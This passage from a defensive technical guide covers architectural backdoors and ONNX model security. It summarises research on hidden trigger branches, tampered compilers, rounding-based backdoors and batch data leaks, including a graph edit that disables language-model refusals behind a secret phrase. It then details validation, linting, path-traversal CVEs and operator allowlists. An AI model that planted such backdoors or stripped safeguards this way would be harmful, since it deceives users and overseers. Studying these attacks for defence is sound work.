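| Separate | Around the main network, joining it later | A second path from the input |
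| Shared | Through the network's own layers | A change to the data early on, with no second path |
| Interleaved | Out of the main network and back in several times | Several small additions, none complete on its own |

The detector can use operators alone or operators and stored constants, and the attacker can aim for one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Combined with the three routes, these choices give twelve types.

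Langford and colleagues built all twelve backdoors into ResNet18. Each worked on 100% of triggered images without reducing accuracy on the rest. When they fixed the random numbers used in training, the clean and backdoored networks had bit-for-bit identical weights. Ten of the backdoors took 22 lines of code or fewer. Eleven slowed the model by between 3.5% and 8%, and the other made it more than a hundred times slower, which someone would presumably notice.

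An attacker can also add a good detector to a model that is already trained. A clean ResNet18 with pretrained weights scored 92.96%, and most backdoored versions scored within 0.1 percentage points of that. The lowest score was 90.76%, from a version with a deliberately imprecise detector.

Exporting can make such a backdoor easier to see. When a developer prints a PyTorch model, the printout lists its layers but not arithmetic written directly into the code that connects them. Langford and colleagues show a backdoored two-layer network whose printout looks normal. An exporter must convert that arithmetic into nodes, so the branch appears in the ONNX graph.

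### Branches in the model code

What a reviewer can see depends on where the branch enters:

| Point of entry | Source code | ONNX file | Program that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Branch | Branch | Branch |
| Tampered exporter | Clean | Branch | Branch |
| Edited ONNX file | Clean | Branch | Branch |
| Tampered compiler, after export | Clean | Clean | Branch |

A branch in the model code is the hardest of these to find by comparing files, because the metadata on its nodes points to real source lines and a second export from the same code contains the same branch. To find it, a reviewer has to read the code, or at least the graph, and ask what each part is for.

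Developers often run model code they haven't read. Hugging Face lets publishers supply Python code with their weights, and users allow it to run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that popular models from Microsoft and Salesforce require this setting, so users have little reason to find it alarming. An attacker could also publish a package advertised as a faster version of a well-known model.

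*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) gives a worked example of a branch that starts in the code of a small person-detection model and ends up in its ONNX export. Ring and Divyanshu work for HiddenLayer, a security company, and finish by recommending its scanner, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious.

Their model decides whether an image contains a person. It has three convolution layers, two fully connected layers and about 2.2 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They asked ChatGPT to add a branch to the PyTorch code that answers "no person" when there is a red square in the top-left corner, and then exported the result. The ONNX graph still contains the original network as a single path. Next to it, a group of extra nodes checks the red, green and blue channels and chooses between the normal answer and the attacker's. The backdoor worked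 in ONNX and after a further conversion to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference.

For comparison, they also trained a backdoor into the weights of the clean model. They added the red square to 30% of the images labeled "person", changed those labels to "not person", and continued training. Finally, they fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data, as a customer might before using them:

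| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Branch in the graph | 76.77% | 100% |
| Branch, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Backdoor in the weights, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model has no backdoor, but it still gave the attacker's answer on 36.16% of images with the red square, presumably because it makes a lot of mistakes. That figure is the baseline for measuring trigger success. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the effect of the weight backdoor altogether, since the success rate afterward was 35.68%, slightly below the baseline. Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the effect.

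The comparison somewhat understates how effective weight backdoors can be. The one tested here lowered accuracy by more than nine points, which a customer might well notice, and it never worked very reliably. In tests by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, a better weight backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and was about as damaging as the architectural backdoor until the model was retrained.

The 100% figures follow almost directly from the design, so they are less impressive than they look. The branch has no trainable weights for fine-tuning to change, and it checks for almost exact pixel values in a fixed place. Ring and Divyanshu added the square to the image digitally, and a red sticker in front of a real camera, under changing light, would probably not work as well. Most importantly for export, their example shows that an ordinary conversion leaves the branch intact.

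**Larger models.** Briglia and colleagues tried the same idea in July 2026 on vision-language models, which work with both images and text. Their branch checks the prompt for a trigger word. If it finds the word, it adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Otherwise, it adds zero.

| Attacker's aim | Model | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
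| Refuse harmless questions about images | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | 100% refused |
| Refuse harmless questions about images | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights | 98.7% and 99.8% refused on two test sets |
| Call harmful images harmless | Both | 100% misjudged |
| Add violence to generated images | FLUX-1 | 91.4% of images for everyday captions, up from 0.0% |
| Add violence to generated images | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.0%, up from about 0.1% |
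| Put women first in image search | BLIP | Women in 65.1% of top results, up from 15.2% |

They also made the two question-answering models identify other makes of car as BMWs nearly every time. On questions without the trigger, both models were as accurate as before.

The search attack was much cruder than the others. The trigger cut the share of searches that ranked the correct image first from 34.8% to 11.7%, so users would get noticeably worse results as well as biased ones.

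Several of the triggers were also very common words. The refusal attack used "image", so a tester who asked "What is in this image?" would set it off. Those experiments show that the branch can control a large model, but not that a branch with such a common trigger would escape ordinary testing. The image-generation attack used a more realistic trigger, a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like the Latin "o".

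Briglia and colleagues changed the models' Python source and did not test exported ONNX files. The detector uses standard operations such as absolute value, sigmoid and maximum, so an exporter would probably translate it without trouble. The added numbers would then appear in the ONNX file as a constant. The code stores them as a buffer rather than a trained parameter, so PyTorch's export metadata might label them as a buffer, and a reviewer could ask what it is for.

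### Tampered exporters and compilers

A tampered exporter can add a branch to a model whose source code is clean. This should be easier to catch than a branch in the source code, because the extra nodes match nothing in the source and won't appear in an export made with a trusted copy of the tool. A branch added by a tampered compiler is harder to catch if the compiler runs after the review, because the reviewed graph won't contain it.

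Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *ImpNet* using TVM, an open-source compiler that turns models into machine code. Their modified version added a detector and a branch during compilation. The backdoor responded to every input containing the trigger and had no effect on clean ones. A reviewer who had read the model's code, training data and exported graph would have found nothing, because the branch did not exist yet.

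A hidden branch could get into an exported model in at least three ways. A user might download a model that someone else has already compiled, as people do when they install a phone app with a built-in model. A company might use a compiler or an online compilation service without checking its source. Or an attacker might offer a useful-looking addition to an open-source compiler, such as support for a new chip, with the backdoor code hidden inside.

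Clifford and colleagues also calculated how hard it would be to hit the trigger by chance. Their image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, or about 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, so random testing has practically no chance of finding it. The text trigger has 22 bits and doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. But 2²² is only about four million, and a defender who knew what style of trigger to expect could perhaps try them all on a small text classifier. The text trigger's protection therefore depends mainly on the defender not knowing its style.

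Hidden branches could also enter through the framework itself. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz on editing models through a compromised framework or coding environment.

### A backdoor with no branch at all

Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared a model's weights to exploit the small rounding differences that appear when a compiler reorders or merges calculations.

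One of their examples shows where such differences come from. A compiler may replace the first of these expressions with the second:

$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\rightarrow\quad 0.1x+0.2$$

A computer using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic calculates 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998 instead of exactly 0.2. In tests on three normal image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that the original and compiled outputs differed by one millionth or less, far too little to change any of the 100 predictions they checked for each model.

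The attack exploits one of these tiny differences. When the trigger is present, an internal value in the prepared model is just below a threshold before compilation and just above it afterwards. Later layers magnify the effect until the prediction changes.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, including ONNX Runtime at its default settings. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance. Under ONNX Runtime, it worked between 96.85% and 100% of the time. On clean images, the original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.93% of predictions. Four existing backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as harmless as clean ones.

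This attack adds no operation to the model, so it is not an architectural backdoor. A reviewer could understand every node in the ONNX file and still miss it, and comparing outputs on clean images would not reveal it either. Anyone who tests a model for backdoors should therefore test the version that will run, on the hardware that will run it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues aimed the attack at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It succeeded 99.79% of the time there, but only at about the level of chance in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware, so testing on a CPU would not have revealed it. The attack may also fail if the attacker guesses the customer's setup wrongly.

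Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental cases in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, and report "natural triggers" in 31 of them. They first adjusted an input until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then looked for the features responsible when compilation changed which score was highest. These triggers are much weaker than a planted backdoor, because almost any change in rounding can reverse two nearly tied scores, and an attacker can't freely choose the new answer. Still, the result shows that a compiled model may disagree with the original on inputs that no ordinary test set contains.

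### Edits to the finished file

An attacker who can change the ONNX file can add a hidden branch without the training data, source code or build tools. Ordinary programming libraries can add nodes to a graph and reconnect existing ones. Küchler and colleagues consider redistribution the main risk, because third parties often convert popular models to ONNX and upload the results to public sites. A customer who downloads such a file may have no original export to compare it with.

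Küchler and colleagues edited ONNX graphs so that one user of a model could attack others. Servers often process several people's requests in one batch to save time. The model should process each request separately, but a few extra nodes can copy data from one request to another. A user who knows the trigger can then receive someone else's answer or replace it.

In another version, the trigger influences what the model writes instead of copying it. With the most favorable settings, this made three language models repeat the user's question in their answers in 93%, 99% and 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. Since the attacker can't choose who else is in the batch, it would be hard to target a particular person this way. Testers will never see this kind of backdoor if they send the model one request at a time.

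Requests in the same batch can also affect each other by accident. Küchler and colleagues checked 1,680 ONNX files from a public collection on Hugging Face. They proved 361 free of such leaks for the input sizes they tested, and found leaks in 269. The cause was DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operator that saves memory by rounding numbers to one of 256 levels. It spaces those levels according to the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values run from 0 to 1, the levels are about 0.004 apart. If another user's request contains a 10, the levels are about 0.04 apart, and the first user's numbers are rounded ten times more coarsely. These leaks would be difficult to exploit. They also seem unintentional, so a reviewer who finds a connection between users can't assume that an attacker put it there.

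In *ShadowLogic* (2025), Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring of HiddenLayer edited the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, so that a secret phrase would switch off their refusals. Normally, neither model complied with any of the harmful test requests. With the phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. (The abstract gives a single figure of 60%.) The edit added only 1.2% to the response time, or about 5 milliseconds to 400, which is too little to notice in everyday use.

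The success rates are well below the person detector's 100%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the trigger failed, because changing how a language model responds to many different requests is much less predictable than replacing a yes-or-no answer. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives fine-tuning, but they think it plausible based on the person-detector experiment.

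Their description leaves unclear whether the trigger appears in the graph as an explicit If node. In the abstract, they write that they disguised the trigger logic to resemble normal model functions, and in the introduction that they disguised the "if" as a matrix multiplication. But in the method section they describe an explicit If node, with the altered calculation in one branch and the normal one in the other. When they discuss defenses, they also include "control-flow nodes" among the changes that comparing graphs would reveal.

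The difference matters for detection because a simple script can list every If node in a file, and a reviewer can then read both branches. If the tested models contained an explicit If node, the 62% and 70% figures don't measure how well a disguised version would work. A disguised version is possible, since Langford and colleagues built their detectors without any If nodes, but it would be unwise to cite *ShadowLogic* as proof that someone has hidden a branch this well in a language model.

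### Cases outside research

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, which reviewed the evidence as of July 2025, found no confirmed case of a working architectural backdoor outside research. The closest thing was a set of warnings from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, about public ONNX and TensorFlow models on Hugging Face that contained structures resembling backdoors. No public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

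One of the flagged files was `SoccerTwos.onnx`. SoccerTwos is a simulated football game that people use to practice training AI players, which makes it an odd target for an attacker. The flag seems at least as likely to come from unusual but harmless game logic. The survey also repeats Guardian's total of 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models, but that figure covers every kind of problem the scanner checks for, so it is not an estimate of how common architectural backdoors are.

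Attackers have used some of the same routes for other purposes. In December 2022, someone got a malicious package into the test builds of PyTorch. Briglia and colleagues (2026) cite an attack on LiteLLM, a library for working with language models, as evidence that their scenario is realistic. Both incidents involved compromised software, not a hidden branch in a model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a branch that never activates causes no symptoms and few people check for one. But attackers may also have had little reason to use hidden branches, because a malicious pickle file can take over the victim's whole computer, while a hidden branch in an ONNX file usually changes only the model's output.

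## What graph validation checks and what it leaves out

Graph validation checks whether a file follows the rules of the ONNX format. The ONNX project provides a Python function for this, `onnx.checker.check_model`, which raises an error if the file breaks a rule and otherwise returns nothing. Calling it takes one line of code and requires neither the original model nor test data, so it is a sensible first check.

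Passing validation means the file is well formed and a runtime can probably load it. Hidden branches consist of valid nodes, so they normally pass too.

### The rules that `check_model` applies

The small network described earlier (Gemm, Relu, Gemm, Sigmoid) can illustrate most of the rules.

The checker starts with requirements for the file as a whole. ONNX's source code shows that it raises an error if the file doesn't state its ONNX format version, or if that version is higher than the checker's own. An outdated checker may therefore reject a valid file. Files in format version 3 or later must also list their opset imports, and older files must not have any. Metadata keys must be unique.

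Nodes must appear in topological order, meaning each node comes after the nodes whose outputs it uses. In the example, Relu uses Y1, so it must come after the first Gemm. This rule also excludes cycles, because two nodes that use each other's outputs would each have to come after the other.

**Single assignment.** Each name in a graph may receive a value only once. If two nodes both produced Y1, a reviewer could not tell which of them feeds Relu. GitHub's *Create error codes and reference pages for checker errors*, a 2024 issue in which ONNX's developers list what the checker can report, includes several related rules. Initializers need unique names, for example, and a node in the graph must produce each graph output. (The developers drafted parts of the list with ChatGPT, so it is a guide to the checker, not a specification.)

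**Operator signatures.** The checker compares each node with its operator's definition, which it looks up by domain and by the version the file imports. Relu takes one input, so a Relu node with two inputs fails. A node also fails if its operator's name is misspelled, as in "Rellu", or if the imported version has deprecated the operator.

Model-local functions complicate this because a function has its own opset imports, which may differ from the model's. According to the documentation of *checker.h* in onnx-light, a separate reimplementation, two versions are compatible for an operator if both lead to the same definition. For Add, a model that imports version 15 uses the definition from version 14, so it is compatible with a function that imports version 14 but not with one that imports version 13.

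Graph validation checks that each tensor has a defined data type. ONNX can store a tensor's numbers in several fields, such as a list of decimal numbers or a block of raw bytes, and a tensor that isn't empty must use exactly one. If the numbers are in an external file, the tensor must contain none itself and must give a relative path to an ordinary file inside the model's folder.

**Shape inference** is optional. The checker works through the graph from the inputs and calculates the type and shape of each value. For a batch of N rows, the example gives:

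$$\underset{N\times3}{X}\;\xrightarrow{\;W_1:\,3\times4\;}\;\underset{N\times4}{Y_1}\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{Relu}\;}\;\underset{N\times4}{Y_2}\;\xrightarrow{\;W_2:\,4\times2\;}\;\underset{N\times2}{Z}$$

The sigmoid keeps the shape of its two-column input, so the output should also have two columns. If the file declares three, the basic check passes but shape inference finds the contradiction. Shape inference generally can't get past a custom operator, because it has no rule for the operator's output shape.

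### Options that change the result

`check_model` has three options, all off by default:

| Option | Effect when set to `True` |
|---|---|
| `full_check` | Adds shape inference |
| `skip_opset_compatibility_check` | Leaves out the comparison between a function's operator versions and the model's |
| `check_custom_domain` | Checks operators in every domain, not just the built-in ones |

Teams reviewing a model from outside should normally turn on `full_check` and leave the second option off.

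The `check_custom_domain` option controls whether the checker requires definitions for custom operators. Under either setting, the checker never examines an operator's code. Suppose a credit-scoring model ends with `AdjustScore`, an operator in the bank's own domain. By default, the checker accepts the node even without a definition of `AdjustScore`. With the option on, the check fails unless someone has registered a definition with the `onnx` package. A legitimate operator can fail for this reason, and a malicious one can pass if its author has registered a definition that matches the node.

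The option can also reject files that ONNX Runtime has optimized, because the runtime's stronger optimizations insert internal operators that aren't part of the standard. It is probably best to run the check with and without the option, and to have a reviewer look at any failure that appears only with it. A team's allowlist should determine whether the operator is permitted at all.

The checker accepts a loaded model, the file's bytes or a path, but it needs a path for models larger than 2 GB. A path is also better for smaller models with external data, because it gives the checker the folder to search for that data.

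ONNX also offers functions that check one part of a model, such as `check_node` and `check_graph`. By default, these use the newest standard operator definitions in the installed package, not the versions the model imports. A node can therefore fail when checked alone but pass when checked as part of its model, or the reverse.

### What the ONNX project promises

ONNX's security assurance case (version 1.2, August 2026) describes validation as "best-effort" and warns that a model can pass the checker even though some of its nodes break the specification. Passing the checker therefore does not guarantee that a model is safe.

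`onnx.load` rejects malformed protobuf data and checks the paths of external files, but it doesn't validate the graph. A program has to call `check_model` separately to do that, so a script that loads, edits and saves a model may never have validated it. For this reason, the assurance case rates ONNX's "fail-safe defaults" as only partial.

The loader also accepts fields it doesn't recognize and keeps them in the file, so an older program can handle files from a newer one without losing information. But a file can therefore contain data that the installed checker has no rules for, and a newer program might use that data.

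The ONNX project aims for memory safety in the checker and shape inference as well as in the initial parsing, but it still finds bugs there. The notes for ONNX 1.22.0 list a fix for shape inference on convolution and pooling nodes, which could read past the end of a block of memory. Another fix is for model-local functions that call each other in a circle, which could exhaust the program's stack. The assurance case describes the project's fuzzing (automated testing with many malformed inputs) as at an "early stage".

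The strictest validation setting, `full_check`, runs shape inference, which exposes the reviewer's computer to more of this code. The setting is still worth using, but the added exposure is a reason to validate unknown files in a sandbox with an up-to-date version of the package. The sandbox should limit memory and running time, since ONNX does not guarantee protection against files designed to exhaust them.

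### Why a backdoored graph is valid

A hidden branch in the credit-scoring model can use an Equal node to compare the application with the trigger value and a Where node to select either the normal score or a high one. The checker confirms that both operators exist, that each node has the right number of inputs, that the nodes are in order, and that no name repeats. With `full_check`, it also confirms that the types and shapes fit together. The branch passes all these checks because it is correctly written ONNX.

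A stricter checker would not solve this, because Equal and Where nodes can be harmless in one model and malicious in another, depending on what the model is supposed to do. A language model, for example, may use them to ignore the padding at the end of a short text. ONNX has no formal way to record a model's purpose, so the checker has nothing to compare the nodes with.

Many accidental errors pass validation for the same reason. The network that lost its Relu node passes because all its names, operators and shapes are still correct, and so does the fraud model whose test threshold became a constant.

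Attackers can run `check_model` before they publish a file, and they have good reason to, because a file that fails would attract attention. A failed check is therefore more likely to come from a bug or an outdated tool than from an attack, but a team should still stop the release until it knows the cause.

### ONNX Doctor

A linter is a program that searches code or data for likely mistakes and reports each one under a numbered rule. ONNX Doctor, by Justin Chu, is a linter for ONNX files. ONNX Doctor's *Rule Reference* lists 64 rules in four groups:

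| Group | Rules | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | 43 | Names, node order, versions, operators, functions and external paths |
| PB | 13 | How the protobuf file stores tensors and attributes |
| ORT | 5 | Whether ONNX Runtime supports the operators and data types on the chosen hardware |
| SIM | 3 | Functions, opset imports and nodes that nothing uses |

Many rules in the first two groups repeat those in `check_model`, but the linter gives each problem its own code, which makes the results easier to sort and discuss.

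**Unregistered operators.** Rule ONNX017 reports a node when the linter can't find a definition for its operator. ONNX Doctor's *ONNX017* lists a misspelled name, a wrong domain and a missing opset import as possible causes. A reviewer can't tell from the message whether the operator is dangerous.

Rules ONNX021 to ONNX025 check the locations of external tensor files. They flag absolute paths, empty paths, paths that lead outside the model's folder, files that the linter can't open, and locations that are not regular files. A model that loads weights from outside its own folder deserves attention, even though the cause may be a careless export script.

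PB007 reports a tensor that stores its numbers in more than one field, and PB003 does the same for attributes. If the fields hold different values, two programs may read the same model differently.

ONNX Doctor is more lenient than `check_model` on a few points. It only warns about a deprecated operator or a format version that is too new, while `check_model` raises an error. But its ORT group also tests whether a particular ONNX Runtime setup can run the model, which `check_model` doesn't, so it is worth using both tools.

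The linter can automatically repair violations of ten of its rules, including all three SIM rules. Reviewers should examine the original file before applying these repairs. An unused node has no effect on the output, but it may be left over from someone's edit, and a repair that deletes it would remove that clue. Repairs also change the file's checksum.

None of ONNX Doctor's 64 built-in rules tests whether a node belongs in the model, so the hidden branch in the credit-scoring example would also pass these checks. Teams can write their own rules, and a bank could add one that reports every If node in a credit model.

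### When the checker and the runtime disagree

Validation is useful only if the checker and the runtime interpret the file in the same way. They are separate programs, and ONNX Runtime has its own loading code and checks. Since a change to that code in May 2026, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Validate NodeArg creation*, the runtime rejects a file if an initializer has no matching entry in the runtime's internal list of values. Before the change, such a file could crash the runtime.

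Some disagreements do little harm. In ONNX, the number of bytes in an uncompressed tensor should follow from its shape:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{product of the dimensions} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

W1 in the example has 3 × 4 = 12 numbers, so at 4 bytes each it needs 48 bytes. But *ONNX check_model Consistency Gaps (Validation Hardening Report)* (2026), posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that `check_model` in version 1.21.0 accepted tensors whose raw data had the wrong length, as well as external files that were too short. These models failed later, when another program tried to use them. For most teams, this would mean a failed deployment after a successful check, which is annoying but hard to miss. Version 1.22.0 added a size check for tensors that pack several numbers into one byte, but its release notes don't list a size check for tensors in general.

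A runtime can also run a model that the checker rejects, and this is harder to notice. Another report on Hugging Face describes graphs in which two nodes use the same output name. `check_model` rejects these graphs, but ONNX's reference evaluator, a simple runtime written in Python, does not call the checker before it runs a model. It stores each result under its output name, so the second result replaces the first. The model still produces an answer, and the user gets no warning that the file is invalid.

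The most serious case is a file that the reviewer's tool and the runtime both accept but interpret differently, because the reviewer may then approve one model while the runtime executes another. *ONNX dual-data-field backdoor*, a proof of concept that a researcher posted on Hugging Face in 2026, demonstrated this with a small classifier that passed `check_model` even with `full_check` on.

The researcher tested `onnx` 1.21.0 and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and proposed fixes for both. It is unclear whether either project has adopted them. The release notes for `onnx` 1.22.0 mention corrections to the checker's "protobuf field checks", but no entry clearly refers to this problem. Development builds of `onnx` 1.24.0 existed by November 2, 2026, so a later release may have fixed it. Until the projects confirm a fix, it seems safer to assume that the mismatch still exists.

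The general defense is to reject ambiguous files rather than guess which interpretation is right. If any tensor stores its numbers in two places, the team should send the file back even if the copies match, because a normal exporter has no reason to write such a tensor. The team should also make sure its tools check every tensor in the file, including those inside attributes, subgraphs and functions.

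Output tests help here too, as long as the team runs them in the runtime version it will deploy. These tests use the numbers that the runtime actually loads, so they can reveal a difference that a reader of the file would miss. But they don't catch differences that affect only untested inputs.

### Reading files outside the model's folder

External data introduces a different risk, called path traversal. Whoever writes an `.onnx` file chooses the paths to its external tensors. If the loader follows a path out of the model's folder, it may read a private file, such as one containing a password or access key, as though it contained weights. The contents become part of the loaded model, and anyone who later receives a saved copy may be able to recover them.

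In the first widely reported case in ONNX, versions before 1.13.0 accepted relative paths that led outside the model's folder, according to OSV's *CVE-2022-25882* (2023). (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.) The developers fixed this, but versions up to and including 1.15.0 were vulnerable to a way around the fix, described in CVE-2024-27318.

Several later cases involved symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. A link's path can be inside the model's folder while the data it points to is elsewhere, so a check that looks only at the text of the path will miss the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* and *CVE-2026-34447* both describe flaws of this type, which the developers fixed in version 1.21.0.

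A hard link is more difficult to recognize than a symbolic link because it is a second name for the same file, not a pointer to it. According to OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026), ONNX's loader checked for symbolic links but not hard links, which appeared to it as regular files. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446*, which covers the same flaw, lists 1.21.0 as the fixed version.

An `.onnx` file can't contain a link, so an attacker has to place one in the model's folder, perhaps by including it in an archive that the victim unpacks. This makes the link flaws harder to exploit than the 2022 flaw, which required only a malicious path in the model file. The link flaws' severity ratings range from 4.7 out of 10 for the hard-link flaw to 8.7 for CVE-2026-27489.

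Saving a model could also be dangerous. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49114* describes a flaw in the function that writes external data. Someone with write access to the output folder could place a symbolic link there in advance, and ONNX would then add the tensor data to whatever file the link pointed to. An attacker could damage or alter any file the victim had permission to change. The flaw mostly matters on shared machines, such as a build server that several teams use. GCVE's *VA-26-233-01* confirms that version 1.21.0 fixed it.

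| Flaw | Problem | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | Path leads out of the model's folder | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2024-27318 | Way around the first fix | 1.16.0 |
| CVE-2026-27489 | Loader follows a symbolic link | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-34447 | Loader follows a symbolic link | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-34446 | Loader accepts a hard link | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-49114 | Saving follows a symbolic link | 1.21.0 |

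According to the current assurance case, ONNX will not resolve external paths outside the model's folder. Given this history, relying on that assurance alone would be unwise. Even after 1.21.0, the developers had to fix a race condition that let someone swap a file after the loader checked it but before the loader opened it. The fix is in 1.22.0, which makes that version a better minimum than 1.21.0.

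Updating the `onnx` package doesn't update the runtime, which opens external files with its own code. A new path flaw in either program would expose very little if the team unpacks each model into an empty folder, refuses any archive that contains links, and loads the model from an account with no access to passwords, keys or other models.

### The suppressed warning in `onnx.hub`

The last flaw, CVE-2026-28500, concerns where a model comes from. In ONNX's download function, `onnx.hub.load`, the option `silent=True` switched off the warning and the confirmation prompt for unofficial GitHub repositories. A developer might well have set it just to keep an automated script from waiting for an answer.

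The function also compared each download with a checksum, but GitHub's *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (2026) points out that the expected checksum came from a list in the same repository as the model. Anyone who controlled the repository could replace the model and update the list to match, so the check could detect a damaged download but not a malicious replacement.

The advisory warns that an attacker could gain access to the machine if the model runs code when it loads. An ONNX file made of standard operators normally can't do this, so a more realistic danger is that the user receives a model with a hidden branch and never sees a warning. Versions 1.20.1 and earlier also have the link flaws fixed in 1.21.0, and the US National Vulnerability Database warns that an attacker could combine the hub flaw with such file-system flaws to steal private files during loading.

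The same database entry, dated March 2026, reports no known patched version, which is now out of date. GitHub's advisory, updated on June 8, 2026, lists 1.21.0rc1, a test release of 1.21.0, as the first fixed version. According to the advisory, the developers fixed the problem by removing the feature. If `silent=True` still works in a team's download script, the script is probably using a vulnerable version of ONNX. The team should update the package and check which repositories the script has used, because updating does not affect models it has already downloaded.

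## Operator allowlists

An operator allowlist names the operators that a model may use. A program checks each new file against the list and either rejects files that contain other operators or sends them to a reviewer. Graph validation accepts any correctly written node, whereas an allowlist can reflect what a team expects of its own models. For example, a bank whose credit models have never needed an If node can leave If off the list, so that a file containing one is held before release even if it is valid.

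The ONNX standard has few enough operators to make an allowlist practical. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, counts 193 operators, and a simple image classifier may need only five of them.

### Collecting every operator

Since an operator's meaning depends on its domain and version as well as its name, the program collects all three for every node. It has to look in the main graph, in the subgraphs stored inside nodes, and in the model-local functions:

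```
collect(nodes, imports):
    for each node in nodes:
        domain = node.domain, or "ai.onnx" if that is empty
        if domain is not in imports: reject the file
        add (domain, node.operator, imports[domain]) to found
        for each graph stored in the node's attributes:
            collect(graph.nodes, imports)

collect(main graph's nodes, model's imports)
for each function in the model:
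    collect(function's nodes, function's imports)
reject or review the file if found contains anything not on the list
```

`collect` calls itself because one branch of an If node can contain another If node. Functions need separate treatment because each has its own opset imports.

A simpler check might read only the top-level nodes:

```
for each node in the main graph:
    if node.operator is not on the list: reject the file
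```

A credit-scoring model might contain the nodes Gemm, Relu, Gemm and Sigmoid, with the last node in the domain `bank.scoring`. That node calls a model-local function named Sigmoid, whose body contains Equal and Where. The simple check finds three familiar names and accepts the file. The full algorithm also finds Equal and Where, and it identifies this Sigmoid as non-standard.

Functions cause two further problems. Since version 10 of the format, two functions can have the same domain and name and differ only in a third label, the overload, so a collector that stores functions by name may read one body and miss the other. Also, if the runtime has an operator with the same name as a function, it may run that operator instead, so approving the function's body isn't enough. The safest approach is to reject functions whose names match an operator in the runtime and check the bodies of the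 rest.

ONNX files can also contain training graphs, which an inference-only runtime may ignore. A released model doesn't need them, so a team can reject any file that includes them.

Tools that list a model's operators can easily miss some. Microsoft's *create_reduced_build_config.py*, which lists the operators in a set of models so that developers can build a smaller copy of ONNX Runtime, searches subgraphs but not the bodies of model-local functions. It also silently skips any node whose domain the model doesn't import, and it skips every node if the file has no opset imports.

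These gaps matter little for the script's purpose. If the script misses an operator that a model needs, the smaller runtime will probably fail to load the model, and the developer will notice. But a security check that missed the same operator would approve the file.

A team should test its collector on files that ought to fail. Layerfault's *onnx-custom-op*, a harmless model made for testing scanners, contains an operator from a non-standard domain. The team can make similar files with a forbidden operator in an If branch, in a function, and in a branch within a function.

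### Writing the policy

The easiest way to write an allowlist is to run the collector on exports the team already trusts and have someone approve the result. A list generated from the file under review would be useless because it would include every operator in that file.

Separate allowlists for each kind of model are stricter than one list for the whole company. If a speech model needs the Where operator, for example, a shared list will also allow it in image classifiers.

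An allowlist needs a consistent rule for operator versions. ONNX Runtime's *Reduced operator config file*, which describes the file that the Microsoft script writes, permits either the version a model imports or the version that introduced the operator's current definition. The second is more convenient for a security list. ONNX doesn't allow a stable definition to change after publication, so an approved entry keeps its meaning. Importing a newer opset causes a rejection only if the definition of an operator in the model has changed.

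The same file format can restrict data types. One example allows Cast, which converts numbers from one type to another, to accept only decimal numbers and 32-bit integers. A security policy can go further and cover:

- **Attributes.** An operator that contacts a server may use only an approved address.
- **Counts.** A classifier with three convolution layers should have three Conv nodes.
- **Positions.** In an image model, perhaps only the first convolution may read the image directly.

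Each extra rule makes a hidden branch harder to add but also causes more false alarms when the exporter changes. A team that ships files optimized by ONNX Runtime also needs separate allowlists for the original export and the optimized version.

### What different operators can do

Operators differ a great deal in how much harm they could do. The defaults in this table would suit a team that receives models from outside:

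| Class | Examples | Main concern | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and data handling | Conv, Add, Reshape, Where | Can change the model's answer | Allow what the model type needs |
| Control flow | If, Loop, Scan | Tests may never run some of the nodes | Review |
| Randomness | RandomNormalLike | The same input can give different outputs | Allow where the model needs it |
| Custom code | `MyCustomOp` | The code is outside the file | Approve together with its library |
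| Precompiled engine | EPContext | The calculation is inside a compiled binary | Allow only if the team compiled it |
| Network call | OpenAIAudioToText | Data leaves the computer | Reject |

Allowing the `If` operator shouldn't automatically allow every operator inside its branches, so the algorithm checks those nodes separately. Random operators make testing harder because a difference between the original and exported models' outputs may come from chance.

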